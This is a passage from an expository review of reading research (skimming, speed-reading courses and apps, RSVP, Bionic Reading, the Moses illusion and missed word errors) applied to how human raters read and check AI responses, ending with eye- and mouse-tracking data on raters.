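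Cues can also mislead readers about what matters. Jayes and colleagues describe earlier research in which marking minor information with asterisks made readers think it was more important. AI responses often contain headings and bold text, which may draw a skimming rater's attention to some claims and away from others. The rater could then more easily miss an error in a sentence without formatting, but these experiments didn't test that.

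### A leaning towards "true"

Duggan and Payne also found that students who had skimmed the whole article accepted 40% of the altered unimportant statements, while students who had read half of it accepted 32%, although they had never seen the other half. In this experiment, skimming made people more inclined to answer "true" whether or not the statement was true.

Duggan and Payne suggest that skimmers may feel they know more about the text than they do. Because they have glanced at every page, most statements about the text will seem familiar to them. Readers who know they missed half the article have a reason to be cautious. The effect appeared again in the experiment with the restrictive hierarchy, but not reliably in the other two. Across all four experiments, skimmers accepted between 34% and 43% of the altered unimportant statements.

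The students read accurate articles and then judged altered statements from memory, whereas a rater looks for errors in a text that stays on the screen. But if skimming makes a claim feel familiar without leaving a precise memory of the source, a rater who has skimmed a supplied document may accept a response that misstates it.

### How the loss grows with speed

No single experiment here shows how much raters would lose across the full range of speeds from 250 to 700 wpm. The table compares the studies that tested comprehension or memory, except the one by Just, Masson and Carpenter.

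| Study | Length of text | Speeds | Effect of going faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masson | 400 to 1,000 words | Several | Similar losses in d′ for important and unimportant statements |
| Carver | 100 words | Several | Similar losses for main points and details |
| Dyson and Haselgrove | About 500 words | Normal and about twice as fast | Lower scores, with similar losses for general and specific information |
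| Strukelj and Niehorster | 146 words | Skimming took about 43% less time | 0.69 fewer correct answers out of five |
| Fitzsimmons and colleagues, pages without working links | 118 to 162 words | Roughly 270 and 530 wpm | 91% correct fell to 86% |
| Duggan and Payne, first experiment | About 3,200 words | 600 wpm needed to finish | Better than reading half on important statements, about the same on unimportant ones |

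Accuracy fell only from 91% to 86%, but Fitzsimmons and colleagues deliberately asked simple yes-or-no questions, which people can answer correctly half the time by guessing. After correcting for guessing, people knew about 82% of the answers when they read and 72% when they skimmed, so skimmers kept nearly nine tenths of what they would have known from reading. If people could answer some questions from general knowledge, skimming lost them a larger share of what they would have learned from the text. When people could click through the pages, accuracy was much lower in both conditions, at 66% for reading and 60% for skimming.

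Duggan and Payne's results suggest a much larger loss for minor details. The same correction for guessing subtracts the share of altered statements that readers accepted from the share of true statements they accepted. After this correction, skimmers knew 30% of the unimportant statements and people who read half the text knew 29%. If the half-readers knew nothing about the pages they hadn't seen, they would have known about 58% after reading everything, so skimmers kept only about half of what a full reading would have given. For important statements, the same calculation gives 55% for skimmers and 76% for a full reading, so skimmers kept nearly three quarters.

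These are rough estimates. The half-readers could probably guess some of what was on the missing pages, which would make the full-reading figures too high. But some of them may not have finished their half, which would make the figures too low. Duggan and Payne also didn't test anyone who had read the whole article at normal speed.

If people get about as many minor details from skimming as from reading part of the text normally, the share they keep should be roughly their normal speed divided by their skimming speed. Someone who normally reads at 238 wpm would keep about 60% at 400 wpm, 48% at 500 and 34% at 700. These figures are extrapolated from one time limit, and the simple questions about Wikipedia articles show that people can do much better when the answers are easy to find or guess. The estimate fits the conclusion of Rayner and colleagues that readers lose accuracy as they read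 faster, and there is no sign that people can skim up to a certain speed without losing anything.

None of these researchers tested how many planted errors people report after skimming a text at several set speeds. Their memory tests could overstate what a rater would miss by skimming, because a rater can look back at the response to check a doubtful claim. The tests could also understate it, because a test statement directs the reader's attention to a particular point, and a rater gets no such prompt.

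## Can training or technology make fast reading accurate?

Skimmers gain speed by skipping words, so they understand less. People who sell speed-reading courses and apps claim that readers can go faster without losing comprehension. If they were right, an AI company could train its raters for a few weeks and have them check twice as many responses a day without missing more errors.

### What the courses teach

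Evelyn Wood, an American teacher, began selling a speed-reading course called Reading Dynamics in 1959. She and later teachers have mostly taught students to take in several words or a whole line at a glance, stop pronouncing words in their heads, and not reread. Many also teach students to run a finger or pen down the page to set the pace.

Good readers make fewer fixations and regressions than poor ones, which gives some logic to the speed-reading advice to practise making fewer of both. But good readers probably look back less because they understood the sentence the first time. Someone who copies their eye movements without understanding as much loses the chance to correct a mistake. The experiments on perceptual span and inner speech give little support to the rest of the advice.

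People claim to read far faster than anyone in those experiments. Some enthusiasts say they can read 30,000 to 40,000 words per minute, according to *The Role of Occipitotemporal Network for Speed-Reading* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). In 2007, Anne Jones, a British speed-reading champion, got through the last Harry Potter novel in 47 minutes, at about 4,200 wpm, and then summarised the plot. But a summary mostly tests the gist, and anyone who had read the first six books would already have known the characters and their goals.

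Some researchers defend fast reading. *Association of Neural Activities in Language Processing and Memory with Rapid Reading* describes a Japanese training system whose developer, Kurita, reports that 80% to 90% of learners become ten times faster after about 50 hours. It also cites studies in which fast readers understood more than slow ones or had better university grades. Those studies compare different people, and people who know more words tend to read both faster and better. To find out whether training works, researchers have to test trained readers' comprehension. One study cited in the article found no decline in comprehension after training.

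### How graduates score

In 1965, Liddle gave a comprehension test to graduates of Wood's speed-reading course and to a control group. The graduates got 68% right and the controls 72%. Carver later gave the same questions to people who had never seen the text, and they got 57% right, so the small gap between Liddle's groups may understate how much comprehension the graduates lost.

If we use 57% instead of blind chance in the formula that corrects for guessing, the graduates had learned about 26% of the answers from reading, and the controls about 35%. The gap of four percentage points is therefore about a quarter of what the controls had learned. This estimate is rough because the 57% came from a different group of people. It also shows that the test was weak, since even the controls got most of their score from what they already knew or could guess.

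Stanford Taylor tested other recent graduates of Wood's programme and found that they did worse, with comprehension close to chance. Homa (1983) tested two people who supposedly read at more than 15,000 wpm. They did badly on comprehension, and Homa concluded that their only notable skill was turning pages. To read that fast at an ordinary rate of about 246 fixations a minute, they would have had to take in about 61 words, or several lines of print, every time their eyes stopped.

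Calef and colleagues (1999) got a more believable result when they tested people before and after a speed-reading course. Average speed rose from 280 to 400 wpm, and comprehension fell from 81% to 74%. 400 wpm is still below the rough limit for recognising every word, so it makes sense that these readers lost only some accuracy. They might have got much the same result without the course, by deciding to read faster.

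Sun and colleagues tested 19 people who had taken an average of about 55 40-minute lessons at a Japanese speed-reading school. According to the training records, their top speed had risen from about 1,070 characters a minute to about 11,280. The researchers showed them and 19 untrained postgraduates texts at 3,000, 6,000 and 9,000 characters a minute while a scanner recorded their brain activity. The trained readers got 64.4% of the questions right and the untrained readers 61.4%, which was not a significant difference.

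Neither group did reliably worse at the higher speeds. Sun and colleagues take this to mean that people could read the fast text about as accurately as the slow. That would be surprising, because even the slow text moved at nearly three times an ordinary Japanese reading speed.

It seems more likely that the test wasn't sensitive enough. Each person answered only 15 questions with three options each, so guessing alone would have scored 33%, and no group answered without seeing the text. Sun and colleagues suggest that people could have found answers by looking mainly at the kanji, the characters that carry much of the meaning in Japanese. In any case, dozens of lessons gave the trained readers no measurable advantage in comprehension, and one member of the research team belonged to a speed-reading school and had no obvious reason to want that result.

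### A score that rewards guessing

Speed-reading courses have often reported progress as a single number, the Reading Efficiency Index:

*E* = *v* × *s*,

where *v* is the speed in words per minute and *s* is the share of comprehension questions the reader gets right. Wood's company advertised refunds for students who didn't at least triple their reading efficiency.

The index is misleading because speed has no upper limit, while the score never falls much below chance. Someone who turns pages at 5,000 wpm without reading and then guesses among four options will get about 25% right and have an index of about 1,250. The table compares this person with someone who reads normally and gets 85% right.

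| Reader | Speed | Score | Index | Index after correcting for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads normally | 238 wpm | 85% | 202 | 190 |
| Turns pages and guesses | 5,000 wpm | 25% | 1,250 | 0 |
| Turns pages and guesses, with one lucky answer in a test of 20 | 5,000 wpm | 30% | 1,500 | 333 |

Correcting the index for guessing helps, but not enough. At 5,000 wpm, one lucky answer adds more to the score than everything the normal reader understood. Even without luck, the index lets speed make up for poor comprehension, so a reader who understands a tenth as much at ten times the speed gets the same score. The people in the study by Calef and colleagues would have raised their index by 30%, from 227 to 296, while understanding less of what they read.

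An AI company could make the same mistake by multiplying the number of responses a rater judges per hour by the rater's rate of agreement with colleagues. A rater who picks at random between two responses will agree with a colleague about half the time, and could get a high score by working very quickly.

### Action against advertisers

In the 1990s, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that acts against deceptive advertising, brought cases against sellers of these products. One involved Howard Berg, who promoted a home-study course called Mega Reading in a half-hour television commercial. The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Howard S. Berg* (1998), quotes Berg describing a child who read a page in five seconds, "comprehending it and retaining it". At 300 words a page, that is 3,600 wpm. The commercial's host, Kevin Trudeau, told viewers they could read up to ten times faster.

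The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that Mega Reading did not teach people to read significantly faster while substantially understanding and remembering the material, and that Berg had no reasonable basis for claiming that it did. Berg settled. The terms, described in the FTC's *Howard S. Berg; Analysis to Aid Public Comment* (1998), bar him from claiming that the course or any similar product can enable anyone to read above 800 words per minute with substantial comprehension. They also require him to have evidence for any claim about how well a speed-reading product works. The FTC (1998) also issued an order against Tru-Vantage, the company that worked with Berg on the commercial.

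These were settlements, so no court ruled on whether the course worked. The 800 wpm limit applies to what Berg can advertise, and doesn't mean the FTC thought people could read accurately at that speed. In an earlier settlement, *In the Matter of Zygon International, Inc., et al* (1996), the FTC required a company that sold products for faster learning and better memory to set aside $195,000 for customers.

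### Recent training trials

Modern apps make similar promises. In *Does speed-reading training work, and if so, why?*, Klimovich, Tiffin-Richards and Richter (2023) tested one such app on 30 German-speaking undergraduates. Some students trained with the app, some had training that made them more aware of how they read, and the rest had no training. Afterwards, both trained groups read about 35 words per minute faster than the untrained group, and comprehension did not differ among the three groups.

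The app's exercises, such as searching for targets on the screen, aim to change how the eyes take in text, but Klimovich and colleagues found no sign that they did. Students who had only become more aware of their reading gained as much speed. Eye-movement records suggest that the trained students saved time mostly by rereading less.

A gain of 35 wpm is useful but small. For someone who normally reads at 238 wpm, it would save about 26 seconds on two 400-word responses. With only about ten students per group, the experiment could have missed a modest loss of comprehension. Rereading less may be fine for a student who wants the general argument, but it is risky for a rater.

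Another kind of training makes people keep up with a computer that erases each sentence from left to right as they read. Zamfira and colleagues (*Enhancing reading speed*, 2024) tested this with 90 Italian university students in three experiments, one of which used ordinary text for comparison. The students read about 40% faster when the text disappeared, and answered questions about it just as accurately.

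This is some of the best evidence that people can speed up without losing accuracy, and it suggests that many of us could read simple sentences faster than we normally do. But the students read one sentence at a time and answered a question right after each. *Adult functional (il)literacy*, an editorial on this and related research, points out that the questions tested only simple, local comprehension and that scores reached a ceiling. If nearly everyone gets nearly everything right at both speeds, a small loss in accuracy wouldn't show up in the scores. The slowest readers also gained the most, so raters who already read fast might gain little.

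It is also unclear how long the benefit lasts. Zamfira and colleagues review earlier experiments in which adults sped up by 10% to 12%, then returned to their usual pace once the text stopped disappearing. Studies of longer programmes have reported lasting gains, but nearly all came from one research group or its collaborators. *Reading-impaired children improve through text-fading training*, a trial with about 120 children, found that reading speed rose as much in children who practised at their own pace as in those who trained with disappearing text. The disappearing-text group maintained comprehension better, as the self-paced group's scores had slipped by the end.

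### One word at a time

Many reading apps use rapid serial visual presentation (RSVP), which shows words one after another in the same place on a screen. The reader's eyes barely need to move, and the app sets the pace. At 600 wpm, each word appears for 100 ms, and at 1,000 wpm for 60 ms.

Spritz, one of the best-known apps, offers speeds from 250 to 1,000 wpm. It positions each word so that the reader looks slightly to the left of its centre, and gives extra time to long words and the ends of sentences. Eye movements (saccades) take up about a ninth of reading time, but the company claimed that they take up 80%, leaving only 20% for processing content. The psycholinguist Julie Sedivy (2014), writing on the blog Language Log, found no references for this claim on the company's website.

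Sedivy's more basic objection is that an app can't predict how long a reader needs for each word. That depends on how rare and predictable the word is, how complicated the sentence is, and how much the reader knows about the subject. On a page, readers adjust their pace for all this without thinking. With RSVP, the pace stays the same whether they are following easily or have just become confused.

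*Workload-Aware Systems and Interfaces for Cognitive Augmentation* (2020), a thesis on reading technology, reports that Rubin and Turano found people read faster with RSVP than from a page, with similar comprehension. An experimenter set each person's speed by listening to them read aloud and adjusting the rate according to their mistakes. Other experiments have found that people can understand a single sentence at about 600 wpm.

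Passages are much harder to read at high speed than single sentences. Potter, Kroll and Harris (1980) presented paragraphs at up to 12 words a second, or 720 wpm, and people remembered less of them as the speed rose. This is probably because people can recognise words and work out a sentence faster than they can store its meaning and connect it to what came before. They can finish this work during the blank screen after a single sentence, but in a passage the next sentence starts before they are done.

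Masson (1983) found that people understood RSVP passages better with short pauses between sentences, which fits this explanation. The pauses use up some of the time that RSVP is supposed to save. Juola and colleagues (1982) found that people understood short paragraphs about equally well in RSVP and on an ordinary page when given the same amount of time, so removing eye movements brought no clear benefit.

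Tests of the commercial versions have also been discouraging. Benedetto and colleagues (2015) found that people who read with Spritz did worse on questions about what the text had stated. They also blinked less, which the researchers thought might tire their eyes. Acklin and Papesh (2017) found that people understood ordinary text better than text presented by RSVP at 700 or 1,000 wpm.

RSVP suits raters even less than it suits most readers. A rater who notices something odd in the last paragraph has to stop the stream and go back to check an earlier sentence, and can't easily compare a response with a source document while the words flash past. Sedivy thinks the method may work for simple texts that spell everything out. Some AI responses are that simple and explicit, but a rater can't know in advance which ones contain an error.

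### Bold letters

Bionic Reading prints the first part of each word in bold. Its makers say the bold letters guide the eyes and that "your brain reads faster than your eye", according to The Conversation's *Can bionic reading make you a speed reader?* The idea is that readers see the start of a word and fill in the rest.

Snell (2024), in *No, Bionic Reading does not work*, had 32 people read 100 short passages from Dutch news websites, half of them in the Bionic Reading format, and found no significant difference in reading time. Beelders (2025), in *Guiding the Gaze*, tracked the eyes of 53 adults as they read two longer passages from Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*. The readers averaged 131.1 words per minute in ordinary print and 130.8 in the bolded version. Their fixations were spread across the words in both formats, so they weren't looking at the bold letters and guessing the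 rest.

Readwise, a company that makes reading software, ran the largest test. Its *Does Bionic Reading actually work?* analysed results from 1,916 volunteers who read halves of two essays online in alternating formats. Participants read 2.6 wpm slower on average with the bold letters, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.2 wpm slower to 0.1 wpm faster. Comprehension was 88% in both formats. The participants were self-selected and the test was not peer reviewed, but Readwise had hoped the format would work.

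Readwise's figures may also explain why some people believe the bold letters help them. About 52% of the volunteers read faster with the bold letters, by an average of 35 wpm, and the other 48% read slower, by an average of 43 wpm. Reading speed varies from one text to the next, so about half the people who try a format that has no effect will read faster with it.

The format may still help some readers. Beelders describes a study in which 30 struggling second-language students read much better after lessons that used it, though the lessons themselves could explain the improvement. In another study, students with learning disabilities felt more motivated but didn't understand more. Neither result gives a company much reason to expect fluent raters to check text faster.

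### What training can do

The best argument for speed-reading courses is that they may teach people to skim better, as Rayner and colleagues suggest. A course can get students to look at headings first, decide what they want from a text, and give up sooner on parts that don't matter to them. In the experiment by Just, Masson and Carpenter, course graduates did slightly better than untrained skimmers on the gist of easy texts, but no better on details.

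This could help a rater decide which of two long responses covers more of the points in the prompt. It helps less with checking facts, because a wrong figure may be in a sentence that a good skimmer would skip.

Knowing the subject probably helps more than any reading technique. A doctor reading a summary of a familiar treatment already knows most of what it is likely to contain, so she can read the background quickly and slow down for a dose or a claim she hasn't seen before. Speed readers can get the same advantage by choosing a familiar book for a demonstration. But the advantage doesn't carry over to other subjects, so the doctor would have to read a response about tax law more slowly.

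A company can help raters get through text faster, without teaching them to read faster, by giving them prompts in fields they know or several responses to the same prompt in a row. By the third response, a rater has already read the prompt and any source document, and has some idea of which facts the responses are likely to get wrong.

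## Why do readers miss errors in sentences they have read?

Skimmers miss errors in the parts they skip, but people also miss errors in words they have looked at directly. Experimenters have found this with misspellings, grammatical errors, misstatements of well-known facts, and contradictions. A rater can therefore read every sentence of a response and still miss an error.

### Seeing the word that should be there

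Potter and colleagues (1993) showed people sentences one word at a time, at ten words a second, and asked them to report what they had read. When a sentence led readers to expect "deck" but contained the made-up word "dack", they reported "deck" 40% of the time. When it contained "duck", a real word that didn't fit, they still reported "deck" 26% of the time.

These readers saw ten words a second (600 wpm) and couldn't look back, so raters with the text in front of them should do better. But something similar seems to happen in ordinary reading. In *Word Misperception, the Neighbor Frequency Effect, and the Role of Sentence Context*, Slattery tracked people's eyes as they read sentences containing words such as "birch", which looks like the more common word "birth". The results suggest that readers sometimes mistook the rarer word for the more common one, and that this depended strongly on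 whether the common word would have made sense there.

### Small words that repeat or go missing

Huang and Staub (2021) open *Why do readers fail to notice word transpositions, omissions, and repetitions?* with a paragraph of Hemingway in which they repeated a "the", left out a "to" and swapped two neighbouring words. They expect many skilled readers to miss at least one of these errors.

To measure how often readers miss errors, Staub and two colleagues (2019) had 51 students read single sentences at their own speed. An ordinary comprehension question followed most sentences, but after 36 the question was "Was there anything wrong with that sentence?" One version of a test sentence read "Amanda jumped off the the swing and landed on her feet." Other versions repeated the noun ("the swing swing"), left out "the", or contained no error. They later gave the same sentences to 17 children aged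 seven and eight.

| Type of sentence | How often adults reported an error | How often children reported an error |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated noun | 90% | 70% |
| Missing "the" | 67% | 31% |
| Repeated "the" | 46% | 18% |
| No error | 3% | 17% |

In similar experiments on swapped words, as in "The boy on sat the school bus," adults noticed about 86% of the errors.

Readers often skip the word "the", which explains some but not all of their failures to notice when it is repeated. Adults who looked directly at both copies of "the" still noticed only 66% of the repetitions. When a noun was repeated, they noticed about 90% of the repetitions even when they had looked at just one copy.

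Readers spent longer on a repeated "the" when they noticed it, but when they missed it, their eyes moved through the sentence as they would through a correct one, without longer fixations or extra regressions. The same was true of swapped words. *Spanish Readers Skip Articles Regardless of Gender and Number Agreement* reports that a later study by Staub and colleagues found the same for missing or repeated short words such as "of" and "to". So a rater who misses an error like this probably won't have even a vague feeling that something was off.

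Staub, Wolf and Dillon got much the same result in *Agreement Errors Disrupt Eye Movements in Reading Only When They Are Detected* (2026), using sentences like "The editor of the magazines are reviewing the articles before publication." Readers accepted most of these sentences, although the verb should be "is". When they accepted one, they slowed down very slightly compared with a correct sentence, and how unexpected the verb was in that position accounted for all of the slowdown.

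One explanation is that readers treat what they see as slightly unreliable evidence of what the writer meant. Psychologists call this the noisy-channel theory, and they express it with Bayes' rule:

P(intended | seen) ∝ P(intended) × P(seen | intended).

The sentence a reader understands depends on how likely a writer is to have meant it and how easily an error could have turned it into the sentence the reader sees. The writer could have made that error, or the reader could have misread the page.

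Some invented numbers show how this could explain the difference between "the the" and "swing swing". Suppose one in 10,000 phrases really repeats a word, and that once in every 100 phrases a reader's eyes land on a "the" they have already processed, so the reader seems to see it twice. An apparent "the the" is then about 100 times more likely to come from the reader's eyes than from the text, so it makes sense to ignore it. If the eyes make that mistake with a longer noun only once in 100,000 phrases, an apparent "swing swing" is ten times more likely to come from the text than from the reader's eyes.

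The theory doesn't fully fit the eye-movement results. In its usual form, readers first perceive the error and then correct it, which should slow them down. Huang and Staub suggest that readers sometimes hold two words in mind briefly before fitting either into the sentence, so they can settle on the sensible version before the error slows them down. A rival explanation is that readers recognise neighbouring words at the same time and lose track of their order. This could explain why readers miss swapped words, but not why they miss omitted ones, or why they miss a repeated "the" much more often than a repeated noun.

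In one experiment that Huang and Staub describe, people were less likely to mentally correct an odd sentence when many of the other sentences were odd too. AI responses are usually fluent, so raters might correct small slips without noticing more often than in badly written text. But none of these studies tested people reading AI text. The results also don't show how often readers would overlook a missing "not", because a missing "the" rarely changes what a response means.

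### Wrong facts that fit the subject

Readers can miss errors of fact even when they know the truth. Erickson and Mattson (1981) asked people, "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" Most people answer "two", even if they know that Noah built the Ark. According to an article on the website Brewminate, 80% of participants missed the error, although the researchers had warned them that some questions would contain errors and had shown them an example.

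Psychologists now call this the Moses illusion. Büttner's doctoral thesis, *Moses and the Ark* (2002), tabulates two decades of research on it. In Erickson and Mattson's first experiment, which used four questions, people missed an average of 52% of the errors. When the questions were turned into statements to judge true or false, the average fell to 27%. Searching for an answer takes attention away from the rest of the sentence, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to how raters would do.

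Readers miss these errors even when they know the relevant fact, which most experimenters check afterwards. In *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, Cantor and Marsh (2017) give the example of readers who see nothing wrong with a reference to the Atlantic as the largest ocean and later show that they know it is the Pacific. People also miss such errors when they can win or lose money on their answers, so lack of effort isn't the only cause.

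Readers miss errors almost as often when the relevant fact is fresh in their minds. In experiments by Reder and Kusbit (1991), included in Büttner's table, people studied the relevant facts just before they saw the questions. They answered much faster, but they still missed 31% of the wrong words, compared with 35% for facts they hadn't studied. They seem to miss errors because people often don't compare a sentence with what they know unless something makes them suspicious.

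Whether readers notice a wrong word depends mostly on how badly it fits. According to *The Moses illusion*, nobody misses the error when Nixon replaces Noah on the Ark. The paper explains that readers first make a rough comparison and look carefully only if they find a possible mismatch. Moses passes the rough comparison because he, like Noah, is an Old Testament figure to whom God gave commands involving water. In a Dutch experiment by van Oostendorp and de Mul (1990), people missed 29% of wrong names closely related to the right one and 16% of less related names.

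This is a problem for raters because the false facts in AI responses are often close to the true ones. A model is more likely to give the wrong decade for an invention, or credit a rival inventor, than to name someone from an unrelated field.

Readers also miss fewer errors when the sentence emphasises the wrong word, and how early the word appears matters less. Van Jaarsveld, Dijkstra and Hermans (1997) put wrong words closely related to the correct ones near the beginning or end of Dutch statements, and people missed about a quarter of them in both places. Brédart and Modolo (1988) varied the emphasis in French statements. People missed 9% of the errors when the wrong name was emphasised with a phrase like "It was Moses who...", and 34% when a phrase of this type emphasised another part of the sentence.

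Baker and Wagner (1987) asked people to read short factual paragraphs and underline any false information, a task more like a rater's. Participants found 80% of the errors in main clauses but only 69% of those in subordinate clauses, which usually carry background information. When "and" joined two equal clauses, they found 78% of the errors in the first and 79% in the second. Participants therefore missed between a fifth and a third of the errors, even though they were looking for them and had the paragraph in front of them.

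Readers can also miss an error when the situation is familiar. Barton and Sanford (1993), in *A CASE-STUDY OF ANOMALY DETECTION*, asked people where the survivors of an air crash should be buried. In the version of their experiment with the largest difference, 80% of people noticed that survivors shouldn't be buried when the crash involved bicycles, but only 26% did when it involved a plane. Presumably people associate plane crashes with deaths and burials, so the question seems reasonable. Sanford, Leuthold and colleagues (2011), in *Anomalies at the Borderline of Awareness*, likewise explain that how hard an error is to detect depends on how well the wrong word fits the general context.

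Whether readers notice an error also depends on the exact word. In Barton and Sanford's results, as Büttner lists them, 60% of people noticed the problem with burying "survivors", but only 17.5% did when the question was about "injured", "wounded" or "maimed" people. Injured people are alive too, but these words only imply it. Only 23% objected to burying the "surviving dead", a phrase that contradicts itself.

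In another of their experiments, adding information about the place of burial lowered detection of the error from 76% to 49%. Similarly, extra detail in an AI response could make an error harder to notice if the detail fits the topic and draws attention away from it.

### Contradictions between sentences

People also miss contradictions between statements in the same text. Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982) gave people contradictory texts and asked how well they had understood them. Many readers missed the contradiction and rated their understanding as high. The researchers called this the illusion of knowing.

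Readers can easily miss a contradiction between sentences, because following each sentence without difficulty makes them feel that they have understood the text. A rater's confidence that a response made sense is therefore weak evidence that its statements are consistent, and asking raters how well they understood the response may not reveal who missed a contradiction.

### Do readers check what they read?

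Psychologists disagree about how much people check what they read when nobody has asked them to. Fernanda Ferreira and her colleagues argue that readers often settle for a meaning that is "good enough" for their purposes. Readers work out the grammar of a sentence but also guess its meaning from how the world usually is, and when the two conflict, they sometimes go with the guess.

Much of the evidence comes from asking people about sentences they have just read. For example, many people who read "While Anna dressed the baby played in the crib" say afterwards that Anna dressed the baby, although the sentence grammatically means that she dressed herself. They seem to keep their first interpretation even after the rest of the sentence has ruled it out.

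Critics object that people may understand the sentence correctly and then misremember it when they answer the question. In *Nonce word evidence for the misinterpretation of implausible events*, Dempsey, Tsiola and colleagues tried to address this objection by not only asking questions but also measuring how long people spent on each part of a sentence and looking at how they completed unfinished sentences. They used made-up nouns for comparison, since readers have no expectations about what a made-up thing would do. They concluded that people do misinterpret sentences about implausible events, and that faulty memory isn't the whole explanation.

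Other researchers think that readers routinely check plausibility without meaning to. Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann (2009) asked people to judge only whether a word was spelt correctly. People were slower to answer "yes" when the word made a sentence false. Murray Singer has found that people take longer to read false statements than true ones. Edward O'Brien, Anne Cook and their colleagues use short stories in which, for example, a character who is a strict vegetarian later orders a cheeseburger. Readers slow down at the order, even if several sentences separate it from the mention of her diet.

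These results are hard to explain if readers never compare a sentence with what they know or have just read. But the results are averages, and Huang and Staub point out, in discussing grammatical errors, that a difference in average reading time can come from only some of the sentences. If readers notice half the errors and slow down a lot for those, the average will rise even if the other half have no effect. The studies of routine checking also tend to use obvious falsehoods about things people know very well, while the Moses experiments use errors that almost fit.

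Both sides can therefore be right. Readers may quickly and automatically check a sentence against whatever knowledge comes easily to mind, and accept it if it roughly fits. O'Brien and Cook's own model allows for this, because in it readers move on once a sentence seems coherent enough, even if the checking is still going on. A mismatch can then come up too late or too weakly to stop them.

Errors of meaning that people fail to report might still affect how they read. The eye-tracking study *Your Very Helpful Brain in Action* found that readers went back to a wrong antonym, such as "high" where the context called for "low", more often than to a correct word, even when they didn't detect the error. The thesis *Depth of Processing and Semantic Anomalies* also found some evidence that people process undetected errors unconsciously, but the effects were weak and need replication. Staub and his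 colleagues found no such effect when readers missed repeated or swapped words. Perhaps readers repair small grammatical errors before these disrupt their reading, but only partly register errors of meaning.

An automatic check also needs something to compare the sentence with, so it won't help with facts the rater has never heard of, or with plausible claims that the source doesn't support.

### Does it help to slow down or look for errors?

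Being told to look for errors does help. Van Jaarsveld and colleagues asked people to decide whether questions contained a mistake. People missed 18% of the errors when the instructions stressed accuracy and 33% when they weighted speed and accuracy equally. Of the Moses experiments, this one comes closest to testing time pressure, but the researchers varied the instructions rather than the time limit.

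Readers also notice more errors when looking for them is their only task. In an experiment by Kamas, Reder and Ayers (1996), people noticed 62% of the errors in that condition and 40% when they also had to answer the questions. Some of the improvement came from people being more willing to call any question faulty, so they would have rejected more good questions too.

Using a hard-to-read font to make people more careful has the same problem. In *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, people who read questions in such a font noticed more errors like the Moses one, but they also gave fewer correct answers to a question with nothing wrong in it. The font seems to have made them trust their first answer less, whether or not it was right. So a rater who flags more sentences isn't necessarily better at telling true ones from false ones.

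The experiments on agreement errors also suggest that the task affects how often readers notice errors. Staub and colleagues report that in earlier experiments, where judging sentences was the main task, people rejected 60% to 72% of sentences like the one about the editor. In their own experiments, where most sentences led to a comprehension question, people rejected fewer than half. The experiments differed in other ways, so the task may not explain all of the gap.

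Proofreading studies show that people read differently when they look for errors. Strukelj and Niehorster describe an experiment in which people looking for misspellings made shorter saccades, looked at words again more often, and slowed down more for long and rare words than people reading to understand.

Schotter, Bicknell and colleagues (2014) found that how people read when checking for errors depends on the kind of error they expect. Some of their readers looked for misspellings that weren't words, and others for misspellings that formed a different real word, such as "trail" for "trial". Both groups became more sensitive to how common each word was, but only those looking for wrong words also became more sensitive to how well each word fitted the sentence. This makes sense, since readers need the context to tell that "trail" is wrong.

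Schotter and colleagues compared how people read sentences without errors, so their results show how readers check for errors but don't measure how many more they catch. The results still suggest that "read carefully" is a poor instruction for a rater, because someone looking for typing errors may not be considering whether the statements are true. In Strukelj and Niehorster's experiment, participants who checked spelling took longer over the text but understood less of it.

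It is much less clear whether reading more slowly helps by itself. The best evidence that speed matters comes from an experiment by Kanwisher (1987), which Huang and Staub describe. People saw sentences one word at a time, and some sentences used a word twice, as in "When she spilled the ink there was ink all over." At 117 ms per word (about 510 wpm), people left out the second "ink" almost 80% of the time when they reported the sentence. At 250 ms per word (240 wpm), the effect disappeared. But the repeated words were not errors, and each word appeared briefly in the same place, so we can infer little from this result about how people miss errors on an ordinary page.

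In normal reading, speed is only weakly linked to missing errors. Slower readers were somewhat better at noticing swapped words, but the correlation was 0.34, so reading speed accounted for only about 12% of the differences between people. For a repeated "the", the correlation was 0.26 and not quite reliable, and for a missing "the" there was no correlation. People also read sentences where they missed an error no faster than correct ones. The seven- and eight-year-olds read very slowly and often looked at both copies of a repeated "the", yet they reported an error in these sentences about as often as in correct ones.

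None of these experimenters gave people different amounts of time to read ordinary passages and counted how many false facts or contradictions they noticed, so we have hardly any tests of how speed affects whether people catch the errors that matter most to raters. Raters who have very little time must miss more errors, because they need time to look back, remember a fact or open a source. But the results so far give little reason to think that reading every sentence more slowly, without comparing it with anything, helps people catch many more errors.

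## How do raters read generated text, and how fast?

Most of the experiments so far used text written by people, and few of the readers were judging its quality. A few research teams have recorded people's eye or mouse movements while they rated AI responses. Their results show roughly which parts of a response raters read and how long they spend on them. None of these teams planted errors in the responses to see how many the raters would miss.

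The largest of these datasets is PreferRead, which de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) describe in *Tracing How Annotators Think*. They recruited 300 native English speakers through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies. Each person read ten prompts and, for each one, chose the more helpful of two responses. The dataset has 1,000 pairs of responses, and three people judged each pair. A pair and its prompt averaged 356 words: 84 in the prompt, 142 in one response and 130 in the other.

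The screen showed blurred text, and participants moved the mouse over it to reveal a little at a time. The computer recorded how long the cursor stayed on each word. This method is a cheap substitute for eye tracking, and earlier research found that it detects much the same skipping and backtracking.

### Which parts do raters read?

De Langis and colleagues counted a word as covered if the cursor rested on it for at least 160 ms. By this measure, raters covered about 55% of the words in the responses and 59% of those in the prompt.

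Even a careful rater would score well below 100% on this measure. Ordinary readers skip about 30% of words, and they can take in "a" or "the" even when the cursor passes over it in less than 160 ms. The texts also contained labels such as "Assistant:", which nobody needs to read. The raters therefore didn't necessarily fail to read 45% of each response.

More worryingly, the skipped words clustered near the ends of responses, especially in the response the rater later rejected. On average, raters skipped about 22 words in the rejected response and 16 in the chosen one. These figures can't include every uncovered word, since 45% of a 130-word response is 58 words. They probably count only the words left unread at the end, which would be about 17% of an average rejected response and 11% of a chosen one.

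De Langis and colleagues think raters often recognise the weaker response early and stop reading it. That saves time, and it does little harm if the response is clearly bad from the start. But a response may begin awkwardly and still give the right answer in its last paragraph, or begin well and end with a false claim.

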